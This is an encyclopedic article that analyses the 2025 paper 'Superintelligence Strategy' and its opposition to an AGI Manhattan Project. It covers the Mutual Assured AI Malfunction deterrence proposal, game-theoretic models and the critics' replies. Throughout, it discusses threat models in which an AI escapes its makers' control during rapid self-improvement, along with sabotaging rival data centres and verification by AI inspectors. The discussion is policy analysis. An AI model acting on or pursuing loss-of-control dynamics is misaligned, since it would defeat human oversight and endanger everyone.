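# Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument against an AGI Manhattan Project

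## The proposed AGI Manhattan Project and why the paper opposed it

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Since 2024, its name has also been used for a proposal that the US government lead a single crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals would sabotage such a programme rather than wait for it to succeed, and that starting it would leave the United States less secure. They instead recommended a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each power holds back because the others could disable its project.

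### The recommendation and its supporters

The proposal took official form in November 2024, in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on what trade with China means for national security, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to AGI. Under this plan, the executive branch would get the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority class in the system that lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers.

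The recommendation doesn't specify a site, a budget or an agency to run the programme. It defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition is much stronger than the usual one and comes close to superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

The commissioners wrote that whichever country takes the lead in technologies that reward the first mover will tip the balance of power. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, as Tong reported in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. The Commission's executive summary is more guarded. It says the United States leads in advanced chips, computing power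 and AI models, and it describes numerous Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government, but not a crash programme for AGI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller case in June 2024, in "The Project," chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*. He offered it mainly as a forecast that officials would step in by 2027 or 2028, once they grasped what was coming, whether or not anyone campaigned for it. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, with the leading companies merging their efforts more or less voluntarily, and did not expect soldiers to run the laboratories.

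But he also thought the project was the only sane option, in large part because of security. He argued that a start-up cannot keep out Chinese intelligence, and that whoever steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) has stolen the superintelligence. He also thought a private chief executive with a superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, whereas American courts, laws and military norms have a long record of keeping armed power in check. Competing companies, in his view, would rush through the most dangerous period, while a single project with a comfortable lead could use part of that lead to work on safety. The lead would also let Washington enforce nonproliferation on other countries, offering them in return a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against those that stayed out of the race.

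Aschenbrenner, the most prominent advocate of an AGI Manhattan Project, wrote about defending the data centres against sabotage and outright attack, and he thought the government could hold the attackers off. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the project for assuming that rivals will acquiesce, but Aschenbrenner did not assume that China would.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, backed an AGI mega-project but preferred the model of the Apollo moon programme, which they saw as an effort by the whole of society. The Commission's own 2025 report led instead with a request for a quantum technology initiative, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

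### "The Manhattan Trap"

A month after the Commission's recommendation, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race also show why it is dangerous. They observed that a race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and only if governments know this and put their own survival first. Under those assumptions, China knows that an American superintelligence could neutralize its nuclear deterrent, so it has a reason to strike before the project finishes, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. An advantage that large also implies that AI would be improving very quickly, which is when it is hardest to control. And whoever commanded the finished system would have the same advantage over American voters and courts as over China.

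Katzke and Futerman found three conditions under which a state could race without provoking a war, but none of them helps much. China might not have recognized what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might keep its project secret, though the scale of the construction makes that unlikely. Or China might refrain from attacking because it expects to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to have time for safety.

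Their main result comes from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race, each side does better by arming whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs, for one of the two states, are these:

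| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table lists each pair of payoffs in the reverse of the usual order; the figures here follow their text.) The game has two stable outcomes. If both states hold back, each gets 10 and would get only 2 by racing alone. If both race, each gets 1 and would get 0 by stopping alone. Which outcome they reach depends on how far they trust each other.

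The payoffs also determine how much a state must trust its rival for holding back to be the better choice. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back then has an expected payoff of 10p, and racing has one of 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p exceeds one ninth, about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman make the same point without the arithmetic. They argue that because mutual restraint is worth so much more than a mutual race, inspections could be far from perfect and still support a treaty.

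The model's weak point is the payoff of 2 it assigns to racing alone. A government confident of winning the race and controlling what it built might put that payoff at 11. If p is the probability that its rival holds back, racing is then worth 11p + (1 − p), which exceeds the 10p from holding back at every value of p, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a government determined to race can accept their model but dispute the payoff for racing alone.

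Hendrycks and colleagues thank Katzke for contributing to their draft, and the two papers share most of a diagnosis. They part over the remedy.

### The three authors and their terms

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models; and Eric Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google (Nolan, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, 2025). Hendrycks also advised Scale AI and Elon Musk's company xAI (No Priors, *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence*, 2025). A single government project would probably have affected the business of Scale AI and xAI, so the group was not disinterested, though this does not determine whether its argument is sound.

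Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang took their vocabulary from nuclear strategy. Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. During the Cold War, deterrence came to depend on mutual assured destruction (MAD). Neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could still destroy it in return. A state with a superintelligence might invent a "superweapon" that ended this balance. The authors call the resulting position a strategic monopoly, meaning power great enough to cancel rivals' nuclear deterrents and leave them at one state's mercy.

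The route they expect is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which many AIs design the next generation. A developer with one AI as good as a leading researcher could run 10,000 copies, each working at 100 times human pace. In theory, the copies would do the work of a million researchers, though experiments would still take time and computing power. Even a tenfold speedup would be enough for the argument, because it would fit a decade of progress into one year. A rival that had been level but started its own recursion a year later would then begin about nine years of ordinary progress behind.

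Hendrycks and colleagues consider loss of control the default outcome of a full-speed recursion, because nobody can test its later stages without risking disaster. They fear that governments afraid of losing would accept a chance of catastrophe of 10% or more anyway. For contrast, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the tolerable chance of igniting the atmosphere in the first atomic test at three in a million.

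### Why rivals would not wait

The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for AI Safety's summary of the paper, describes a dilemma for China. If the American project works and its makers stay in control, China faces a state that can dictate terms to it. If they lose control, China is in danger along with everyone else. China therefore does not need to decide whether anyone can control superintelligence to see the project as a threat. The United States cannot easily reassure China, because better safety work lowers the risk of an accident but also makes a successful American monopoly more likely.

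The rival would do better to act while the project is still under construction or in training, because once a controlled superintelligence exists, the rival may no longer be able to resist it.

A simple sum shows when a rival would act. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not the authors' own. Let q be the chance that the project succeeds, L the rival's loss if it does, s the chance that sabotage works, and E the cost of the escalation that sabotage would set off. The rival gains from sabotage when

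s × q × L > E

With L = 100, s = 0.5 and E = 10, the rival attacks if the project's chance of success, q, is above 0.2, the point at which qsL equals E. For example, qsL is 15 at q = 0.3, so the rival attacks, but only 5 at q = 0.1, so it waits.

The risk that a project's makers lose control of it gives a rival more reason to attack sooner. Suppose this has a 0.15 chance of happening, and the rival would again lose 100. At q = 0.1, the sum is now 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.15) × 100 = 12.5. This is more than 10, so the rival attacks even though it expects the project to fail.

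The builder can also raise the tipping point. Hardening, or protecting the facilities against attack, might cut s to 0.2, which would move the tipping point to q = 0.5. With s back at 0.5, a threat of retaliation that doubled E would move it to q = 0.4. In these terms, Aschenbrenner was betting that the government could make s small, while Hendrycks and colleagues bet that s will stay large. Much of the later criticism concerns the second bet and whether a rival could estimate q at all.

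Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang picture the project as a compound in the American desert, full of chips requisitioned by the government, which rivals could easily watch by satellite and attack pre-emptively. They also argue that a large fraction of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. In a companion post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks added that many others would fail to get a security clearance, and that protecting the project's secrets from a superpower would take so much time and money that American AI would become less competitive. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), an investigation that drew on former cyber operatives and data centre executives, lends some support to these security concerns. It found the American supply chain for AI infrastructure highly exposed to espionage and to operations meant to deny its use, partly because key data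 centre components come from Chinese manufacturers. It concluded that the United States must fix these weaknesses whether or not it launches a national project, so both supporters and opponents of a project can cite the finding.

If s stays large, the project undermines the security it was meant to provide. The United States pays for the programme, announces its ambition, and ends up in a confrontation in which its most valuable facility is the obvious target.

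### The tree of outcomes

Hendrycks and colleagues use a branching diagram to show how a superintelligence Manhattan Project could unfold. China first either "maims" the project, their word for any attack meant to disable a rival's AI project, or leaves it alone. If China leaves it alone, one of the two countries pulls ahead. The leader then either keeps or loses control of its recursion, and a controlled recursion may or may not produce a superweapon. The four possible outcomes are escalation, omnicide (the death of everyone), the United States crushed, and China crushed.

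The project gives its backers the victory they wanted only if China refrains from sabotage and the United States gets ahead, keeps control and builds the superweapon. In the quietest scenario, the American project runs undisturbed and stays under control but yields nothing decisive. The balance of power hardly changes, and Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call extreme escalation the typical outcome and omnicide the worst foreseeable one.

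The diagram shows how many things have to go right, but it gives no probabilities, so "typical" is a judgement. A supporter of the project could accept every branch and still give the winning path an 80 per cent chance. The tree also starts from the decision to launch, so it does not show what happens if the United States declines and China goes ahead, the scenario that worried Aschenbrenner most. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang answer that the United States could maim a Chinese project too, which depends on the whole MAIM framework.

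### The other strategies they rejected

Hendrycks and colleagues also briefly dismiss two familiar alternatives to the project. One is a hands-off strategy, in which the government would impose no requirements on AI companies, let them sell chips to any buyer, and encourage them to publish the weights of advanced models. Its defenders believe that AI favours defence over attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think it favours attack in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they call the strategy neither credible nor coherent as national security policy.

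A voluntary moratorium would stop development immediately, or when tests reveal a dangerous capability such as hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* objects that militaries want exactly those capabilities. It also argues that each government would suspect the others of continuing in secret, that no adequate means of verification exists, and that states will break a treaty that isn't backed by the threat of force.

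This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say a superintelligence project would be easy to see from orbit, and Katzke and Futerman cite the same visibility to argue that states could verify a treaty against such projects. Seeing a building is different from knowing what runs inside it, but that difficulty applies to a government choosing targets for sabotage as well as to an inspector. The question has stayed open. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues later used a formal model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

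### What exactly they opposed

One could object to an AGI Manhattan Project because the government would run it, because it would move fast, or because it would aim for a monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* criticizes all three, but its argument about sabotage supports only the objection to monopoly.

The paper's main objection would apply to a company's project as well as a government's. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to disable threatening AI projects in general, and the espionage targets they discuss include projects at companies. A company whose recursive AI development could give Washington a strategic monopoly would threaten Beijing about as much as a federal laboratory would. They reject nationalization in favour of light legislation such as mandatory testing, but treat that as a separate question from how power should be distributed among states. A government project would,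 however, make the intent clearer. Hendrycks's *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes rivals reacting to an actor that is "transparently aiming" for decisive advantage, and an act of Congress with "Manhattan" in its title would make that aim very plain.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object to speed only in a recursion run at full speed under competitive pressure, since that is how a state would reach a monopoly and also how it would most likely lose control. They favour more chip factories at home and wider military use of AI, and they write that their measures would stabilize progress without halting it. They even allow for superintelligence eventually, through a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and an agreed division of the benefits.

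The remaining objection is to the bid for monopoly, but the paper argues against a more extreme plan than the proposal it cites. The Commission asked for American leadership in AGI and for contracts with several companies. It did not ask for a desert compound or name strategic monopoly as the goal. The secure location and the single merged effort are closer to the plan in *Situational Awareness*. The argument applies to the recommendation as written only if Beijing would see a race for AGI as a bid for monopoly. It might well, given the project's name and the Commission's definition of AGI. But contracts spread over many companies and sites would give a saboteur a less obvious target than one compound.

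A private laboratory that began using AI to develop better AI at full speed would invite sabotage as surely as a federal one, while a large public programme on the Apollo model, with its results widely shared, might not. In both cases, whether China resorted to sabotage would depend on what its government believed the computers were for.

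## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the paper's alternative

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the threat of sabotage, which would doom a Manhattan Project, could also keep the peace. They believe states could reach a standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), without long treaty negotiations, because governments need only recognize their position. The result might be a stalemate that delays superintelligence, prevents many scenarios in which someone loses control of it, and keeps any state from gaining a strategic monopoly.

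Whether the threat works depends on the builder's calculation. As an illustration, with invented numbers, let V be the value of a successful project to the state that builds it, q the chance that it would succeed if left alone, C its cost, and m the chance that a rival disables it first. Starting the project pays when

(1 − m) × q × V > C

With V = 100, q = 0.5 and C = 10, the project is worth starting unless the chance of sabotage is at least 80 per cent. If the prize is ten times larger, that chance has to be at least 98 per cent. The "assured" in the name therefore matters a great deal, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the prize could be control of the world. A lower chance of sabotage would deter a government that also feared a wider war or losing control of its own AI.

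Several rivals would deter a state better than one would. Hendrycks and his co-authors write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers the risk unacceptable, so the most nervous power capable of sabotage determines how far any state can go.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rank the possible attacks by severity on an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, because a state has to know what its rival is building before it can decide whether to interfere. Next comes covert sabotage, which they compare to Stuxnet, the malicious software aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Above that are overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them, and then physical strikes on the same targets. The top rung is wider hostilities, such as attacks on many data centres at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

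Hendrycks and colleagues allow that a leader might order a missile strike if the alternative seemed to be letting one actor dominate or destroy the world. But they think strikes are probably unnecessary, because cyberattacks could badly disrupt a project with little diplomatic fallout. In an interview for the legal site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks called strikes extremely escalatory and "pretty needless". A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* countered that cyberattacks cannot reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that AI companies have dozens of large data centre campuses. If that is right, a determined saboteur would have to escalate beyond cyberattacks sooner than Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

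Secrecy also makes sabotage less useful as a warning. Training an AI model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so its developers may not be able to tell sabotage from bad luck. This makes covert sabotage safer for the saboteur, but a developer who blames bad luck may try again. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, which would help even if particular attacks stayed secret.

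They also want states to develop better cyberattacks against AI projects, so that governments have an option between a missile strike and doing nothing. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that China hardly needs to expand its spying because American AI is "basically an open book", but that the United States should improve its ability to spy on projects abroad.

### Why a project could not be shielded

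Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not escape the standoff by hardening its data centres. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, so the state would have to build underground, where construction takes three to five times as long, adding several years. Total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars, including some money that would otherwise buy AI chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and expanding the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be close to impossible.

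Even a finished bunker would leave the project exposed to hackers and to its own staff. Rivals could also sabotage the site during its long construction, or threaten something else the builder values until the builder gave up. Such threats are the hardest for a builder to guard against, because rivals don't need to reach the computers. They are also the most dangerous to carry out, since doing so takes both states to the top of the escalation ladder.

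The argument about cost is weaker for a state that expects a strategic monopoly. Several hundred billion dollars is a lot for a data centre, but a superpower might pay it for control of the world. The delay probably matters more. A project that spends several extra years building underground may lose the race to a rival that builds on the surface, and it gives every other state those years to respond.

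In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks therefore recommends that AI companies concentrate on stopping terrorists, other non-state attackers and disloyal insiders. He considers protection against a superpower, the highest level on the security scale he uses, far harder to achieve and much less important. With Frazier and colleagues, he also said that such protection would make the standoff less stable. An American laboratory would thus remain open to Chinese intelligence, partly by design. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a company that got much better at catching disloyal insiders would also catch some who work for a foreign state.

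### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think MAIM would arise by default but would need to be maintained. Most of the measures they propose for this have Cold War precedents.

The first measure is to make the escalation ladder clear to everyone. Nuclear rivals mapped the steps leading towards a launch so that neither would misread the other, and AI powers would do the same for the steps from espionage to strikes. A state that recognized a cyberattack as a limited act against one project would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a war. Clarity only helps with governments that weigh costs and benefits, which is one reason the authors want to keep large stocks of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists.

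Hendrycks and colleagues draw their advice against hardening data centres from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. A state with good enough defences might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, so each side accepted its own vulnerability to reassure the other. The paper proposes similar understandings against fortifying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such fortification impractical, but they worry that even a rumour of it could frighten a rival into acting.

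Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centres in remote places, which they call "city avoidance". They write that the superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from big populations during the Cold War. Hendrycks, with Frazier and colleagues, has also used the term for aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. Both practices are meant to protect civilians. An attacker would also face milder consequences for striking a remote site, which makes the threat more believable but gives a government less reason to hesitate before carrying it out.

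A saboteur also has to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs chatbots. The authors cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding military deployments. They expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would give rivals better information than espionage. Ordinary AI services would then be less likely to suffer in a blanket attack.

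Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that AI might provoke sabotage if it could locate nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an effective missile defence. Either ability could leave a country unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He did not expect expertise in virology to provoke sabotage. Terrorists could make very dangerous use of it, but it would interest a superpower less, and the superpowers have good reason to cooperate in keeping it from spreading.

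A human inspector who sees enough to judge a project may also learn its secrets. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting instead, examining code and commands on site and reporting only whether the facility was complying, perhaps with a single yes or no. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible, and they want more technical work on such tools. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting AI.

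Finally, they mention joint off-switches, which would let states stop a project together. Verification and joint off-switches are the cooperative equivalents of espionage and sabotage, which a state can carry out alone. The more states rely on the cooperative methods, the less MAIM resembles a campaign of sabotage and the more it resembles arms control backed by a threat.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

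Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a supplement to mutual assured destruction. In a pair of diagrams, one for nuclear weapons and one for AI, they class mutual disarmament and bids for dominance as unstable and a standoff as stable. Both standoffs rest on shared vulnerability, but the threats work quite differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to deter | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
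| When the other side acts | After the attack | Before the project is finished |
| What it threatens to destroy | The attacker's society | The project, if escalation stays limited |
| What happens if deterrence fails | Both sides suffer destruction | The rival may still stop the project |
| Defences that would upset the balance | Missile defences | Hardened data centres |

The difference in timing helps make MAIM's threat credible. Under MAD, a government that has just suffered a nuclear attack gains little by destroying the attacker, so strategists had to worry about whether it would retaliate. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project stops the project, which is what it wanted, so it has a reason to carry out the threat even after deterrence has failed.

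But the same feature makes MAIM more likely to produce actual attacks. Under nuclear deterrence a state waits until somebody strikes, and a launch is hard to mistake, whereas MAIM requires a state to act on a forecast of what a rival's computers will do, early enough for sabotage to work. Waiting brings better evidence but may leave too little time. Stuxnet is a closer precedent than the nuclear standoff in this respect, because it also targeted a programme before there was a finished weapon.

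Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD and that "this isn't just a repeat of nuclear history". He also compared MAIM to China's restraint in not taking down the American power grid, which he thought it could do without great difficulty. But that comparison, like MAD, rests on retaliation, since China holds back partly because it expects the United States would respond in kind.

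### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that AI powers are already in the MAIM position and recommend that they preserve it. Someone could accept that American data centres are vulnerable and still want the government to end that vulnerability as soon as it can.

Hendrycks and colleagues vary in how firmly they claim that MAIM already exists. In the abstract, they write that it "already describes the strategic picture" facing AI superpowers. In the executive summary, they write more cautiously that states are "already approaching" such a dynamic. Hendrycks was more cautious still when he told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later and did not think China had been paying attention to the idea. He expected governments to come round to it as AI became more prominent.

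These statements are consistent only if being vulnerable to attack is different from being deterred by the threat of one. Data centres may well be open to attack today. Deterrence begins when a government holds back because it expects an attack, and by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's own account that requires both sides to understand the situation. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, citing the writer Robert Wright, raised the related point that if sabotage is rational, a rival should already have begun it. Hendrycks's remarks to Frazier suggest that a rival may not have done so because its leaders do not yet believe superintelligence is close. If that is the reason, MAIM was still a forecast in March 2025.

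Another reader, who promoted *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* to its forum's curated list, praised the paper's candour but disliked its habit of presenting what the authors wanted as inevitable, and suspected an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The criticism has some merit, but the habit is less of a fault than usual when the subject is deterrence. If enough officials in Washington and Beijing believed that a bid for monopoly would be sabotaged, that belief would itself discourage the bid.

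The authors have also shifted their emphasis from sabotage to the threat of it. In the executive summary that Hendrycks posted at the launch, states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The authors revised the paper once, on 14 April 2025, and the summary now appears to refer to states threatening sabotage instead. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already used similar language in TIME in the week of the release, writing in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that rivals might turn to "threatening sabotage rather than cede power". In the abstract of the revised version, however, a bid for dominance is still "met with preventive sabotage by rivals".

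The change of emphasis matters because if a threat works, no sabotage takes place. Later that year, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) separated the two parts more clearly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They predicted that capable nations would probably threaten to sabotage projects that endangered their survival, and argued that stabilizing measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang advise governments to prepare for sabotage, improve their cyberattacks and let rivals know that they are ready. They do not urge anyone to attack a data centre, but they describe strikes as something leaders may contemplate, and they want any conflict to stay confined to AI projects. A government that took this advice would have to be willing to carry out its threats, since a bluff stops deterring rivals once one of them tests it.

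### The rest of the strategy and the way out

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy, and it does nothing about terrorists, who may not care about retaliation. The second part, nonproliferation, would keep dangerous AI out of their hands. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licensing sales of advanced chips, tracking where the chips go and equipping them to report their location, much as governments track enriched uranium. Companies would protect model weights from theft and build safeguards against misuse into their systems. The third part, competitiveness, covers how a state can gain strength from AI without seeking a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues want wider military use of AI and more domestic chip factories, which would matter in a crisis over Taiwan. They also want easier immigration for AI scientists, legal rules for AI agents, and measures to limit the political disruption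 from automation. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the powers could keep competing in robotics, chips and drones without racing to superintelligence.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not want the standoff to last for decades, and they expect the benefits of more capable AI to give states a growing reason to accept inspections. They propose to end it through the slow, jointly supervised recursion, run in a controlled environment with shared benefits. In his conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said this would come "much later on."

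Such a project would address both fears that drive sabotage. Slow, supervised work should lower the chance of losing control, and shared benefits would give other states less reason to fear the project's success. The participants would still have to make sure none of them used the results to run a faster recursion alone. The threat of sabotage would therefore have to remain after the standoff had officially ended, at least until the supervised project was too far ahead for a defector to catch up.

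## The critics of 2025 and the authors' reply

RAND, an American research organisation, published an early critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), on 13 March 2025, the same month as the paper. More critics followed over the spring and summer, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several of them on 22 September. Most of the critics agreed that a race to superintelligence could lead to war, but doubted that threats of sabotage would make war less likely.

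### Would a lead be decisive?

Sabotaging a superpower's AI project is worth the risk only if the project might leave its rivals helpless. In April 2025, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney gave several reasons why it might not. They argued that AI had improved at a manageable pace since 2022, with China only about six months behind, and that this might continue. If an American laboratory did pull ahead, China could probably steal its model. States could also probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate, even against an enemy with better AI.

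In their July paper *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) developed the point about gradual progress by imagining AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. They added that a very fast recursion would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and then no state would dominate.

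Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a recursion could turn a lead of months into dominance. They noted that most leading AI companies plan to automate their research, and argued that governments cannot base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong about what will follow.

They did not say why theft would fail to close the gap. A reader who defended the paper in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggested that stealing a model is itself a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the leader's advantage. But a rival that can keep up by stealing has much less reason to disable anything, and theft does not slow AI development. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, gives the better answer that China has fewer chips than the United States, so it might not be able to compete even with the same models.

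The nuclear objection is harder to answer. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), states could take countermeasures against submarine-hunting and missile defence that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They attribute this argument to the political scientist James Fearon, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Delaney adds that a disarming attack that mostly worked could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja mention missile defences and cyberweapons as ways to undermine nuclear deterrence but do not consider how a rival would counter them.

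The critics are therefore more convincing about what a lead would achieve. MAIM, however, requires only that a rival fear the worst, and as Rendall and colleagues point out, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Wildeford and Delaney thought that a government would have to be very confident of the danger before it risked a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on AI projects, that military hackers need little excuse to prepare attacks on them, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. This is good reason to expect both governments to have plans for sabotage, but weaker evidence that their leaders would use them.

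### Could rivals see the danger in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) described two mistakes a government could make. The article appeared in August in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which also published the reply. In Arnold's example of a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is close to superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud computing service. The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates. In the example of a false negative, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone tries to stop it.

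Arnold thought four problems made such mistakes likely:

- Chips, computing power and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, which also depends on better algorithms, model designs and use of data. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American counterparts.
- A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it and governments can respond.
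- Development may be spread over many laboratories and sites, each of which a rival would have to watch.
- Espionage can itself cause a confrontation, since a rival can also use it to copy a project, and each side has a motive to spread false information that makes its progress look slower than it is.

Under these conditions, each government might fear that the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, and so be tempted to attack first.

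David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, had raised a related objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (April 2025). Hendrycks had proposed fully automated AI research as a red line. Abecassis replied that such research might move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond, and that this line was in any case the last possible moment to act. An earlier line is hard to draw. A model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research, developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A state could also approach the line in steps so small that none would seem to justify an attack.

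Abecassis also argued that the plan is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but a state that cannot yet see into its rival's data centres does not know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, but Abecassis thought other states would resist that as blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that in most projections a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. If that proved too optimistic, inspections could help states enforce earlier red lines. They also said that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have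 to be. In a similar example from Delaney, Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

These examples show that a state can be vague about how it will respond. They do not help with Arnold's problem, because everyone can tell when a power grid has failed or a jet has crossed a border. A recursion happens inside a computer, and a rival may not know whether it has started. Being vague about the punishment can make a potential offender more careful, but doubt about whether an offence has occurred leads to attacks on projects that have done nothing wrong.

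If a recursion is very fast, rivals will not notice in time, but if it is very slow, nobody may gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja's forecast of months to years supports their strategy, since Delaney considers that slow enough for China to notice and respond. But they have no good answer to the circularity of relying on inspections that the threats are supposed to obtain.

Researchers at MIRI proposed a way around this problem. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argued that rivals must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. States could lengthen that time by dismantling data centres and chip factories. Abecassis wanted red lines around chip production or large concentrations of computing power, which are much easier to monitor than research.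 But these measures would require governments to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had hoped to let them keep competing.

### Would the threat deter?

Rehman and colleagues objected that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or refuses and suffers a successful attack. Halting therefore has "essentially the same costs" as being attacked, so the state might as well refuse and risk the attack.

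Suppose, using invented numbers, that success would be worth 100 to a state and that sabotage would stop its project 90 per cent of the time. Racing then has an expected gain of 10, while halting gains nothing. The state will be deterred only if racing also brings an expected loss of more than 10, whether from money it would still have to spend on the project or from penalties such as sanctions. Money already spent doesn't count, because halting would not recover it. A penalty that applied only when the sabotage worked would have to be a little above 11, since the state would escape it one time in ten.

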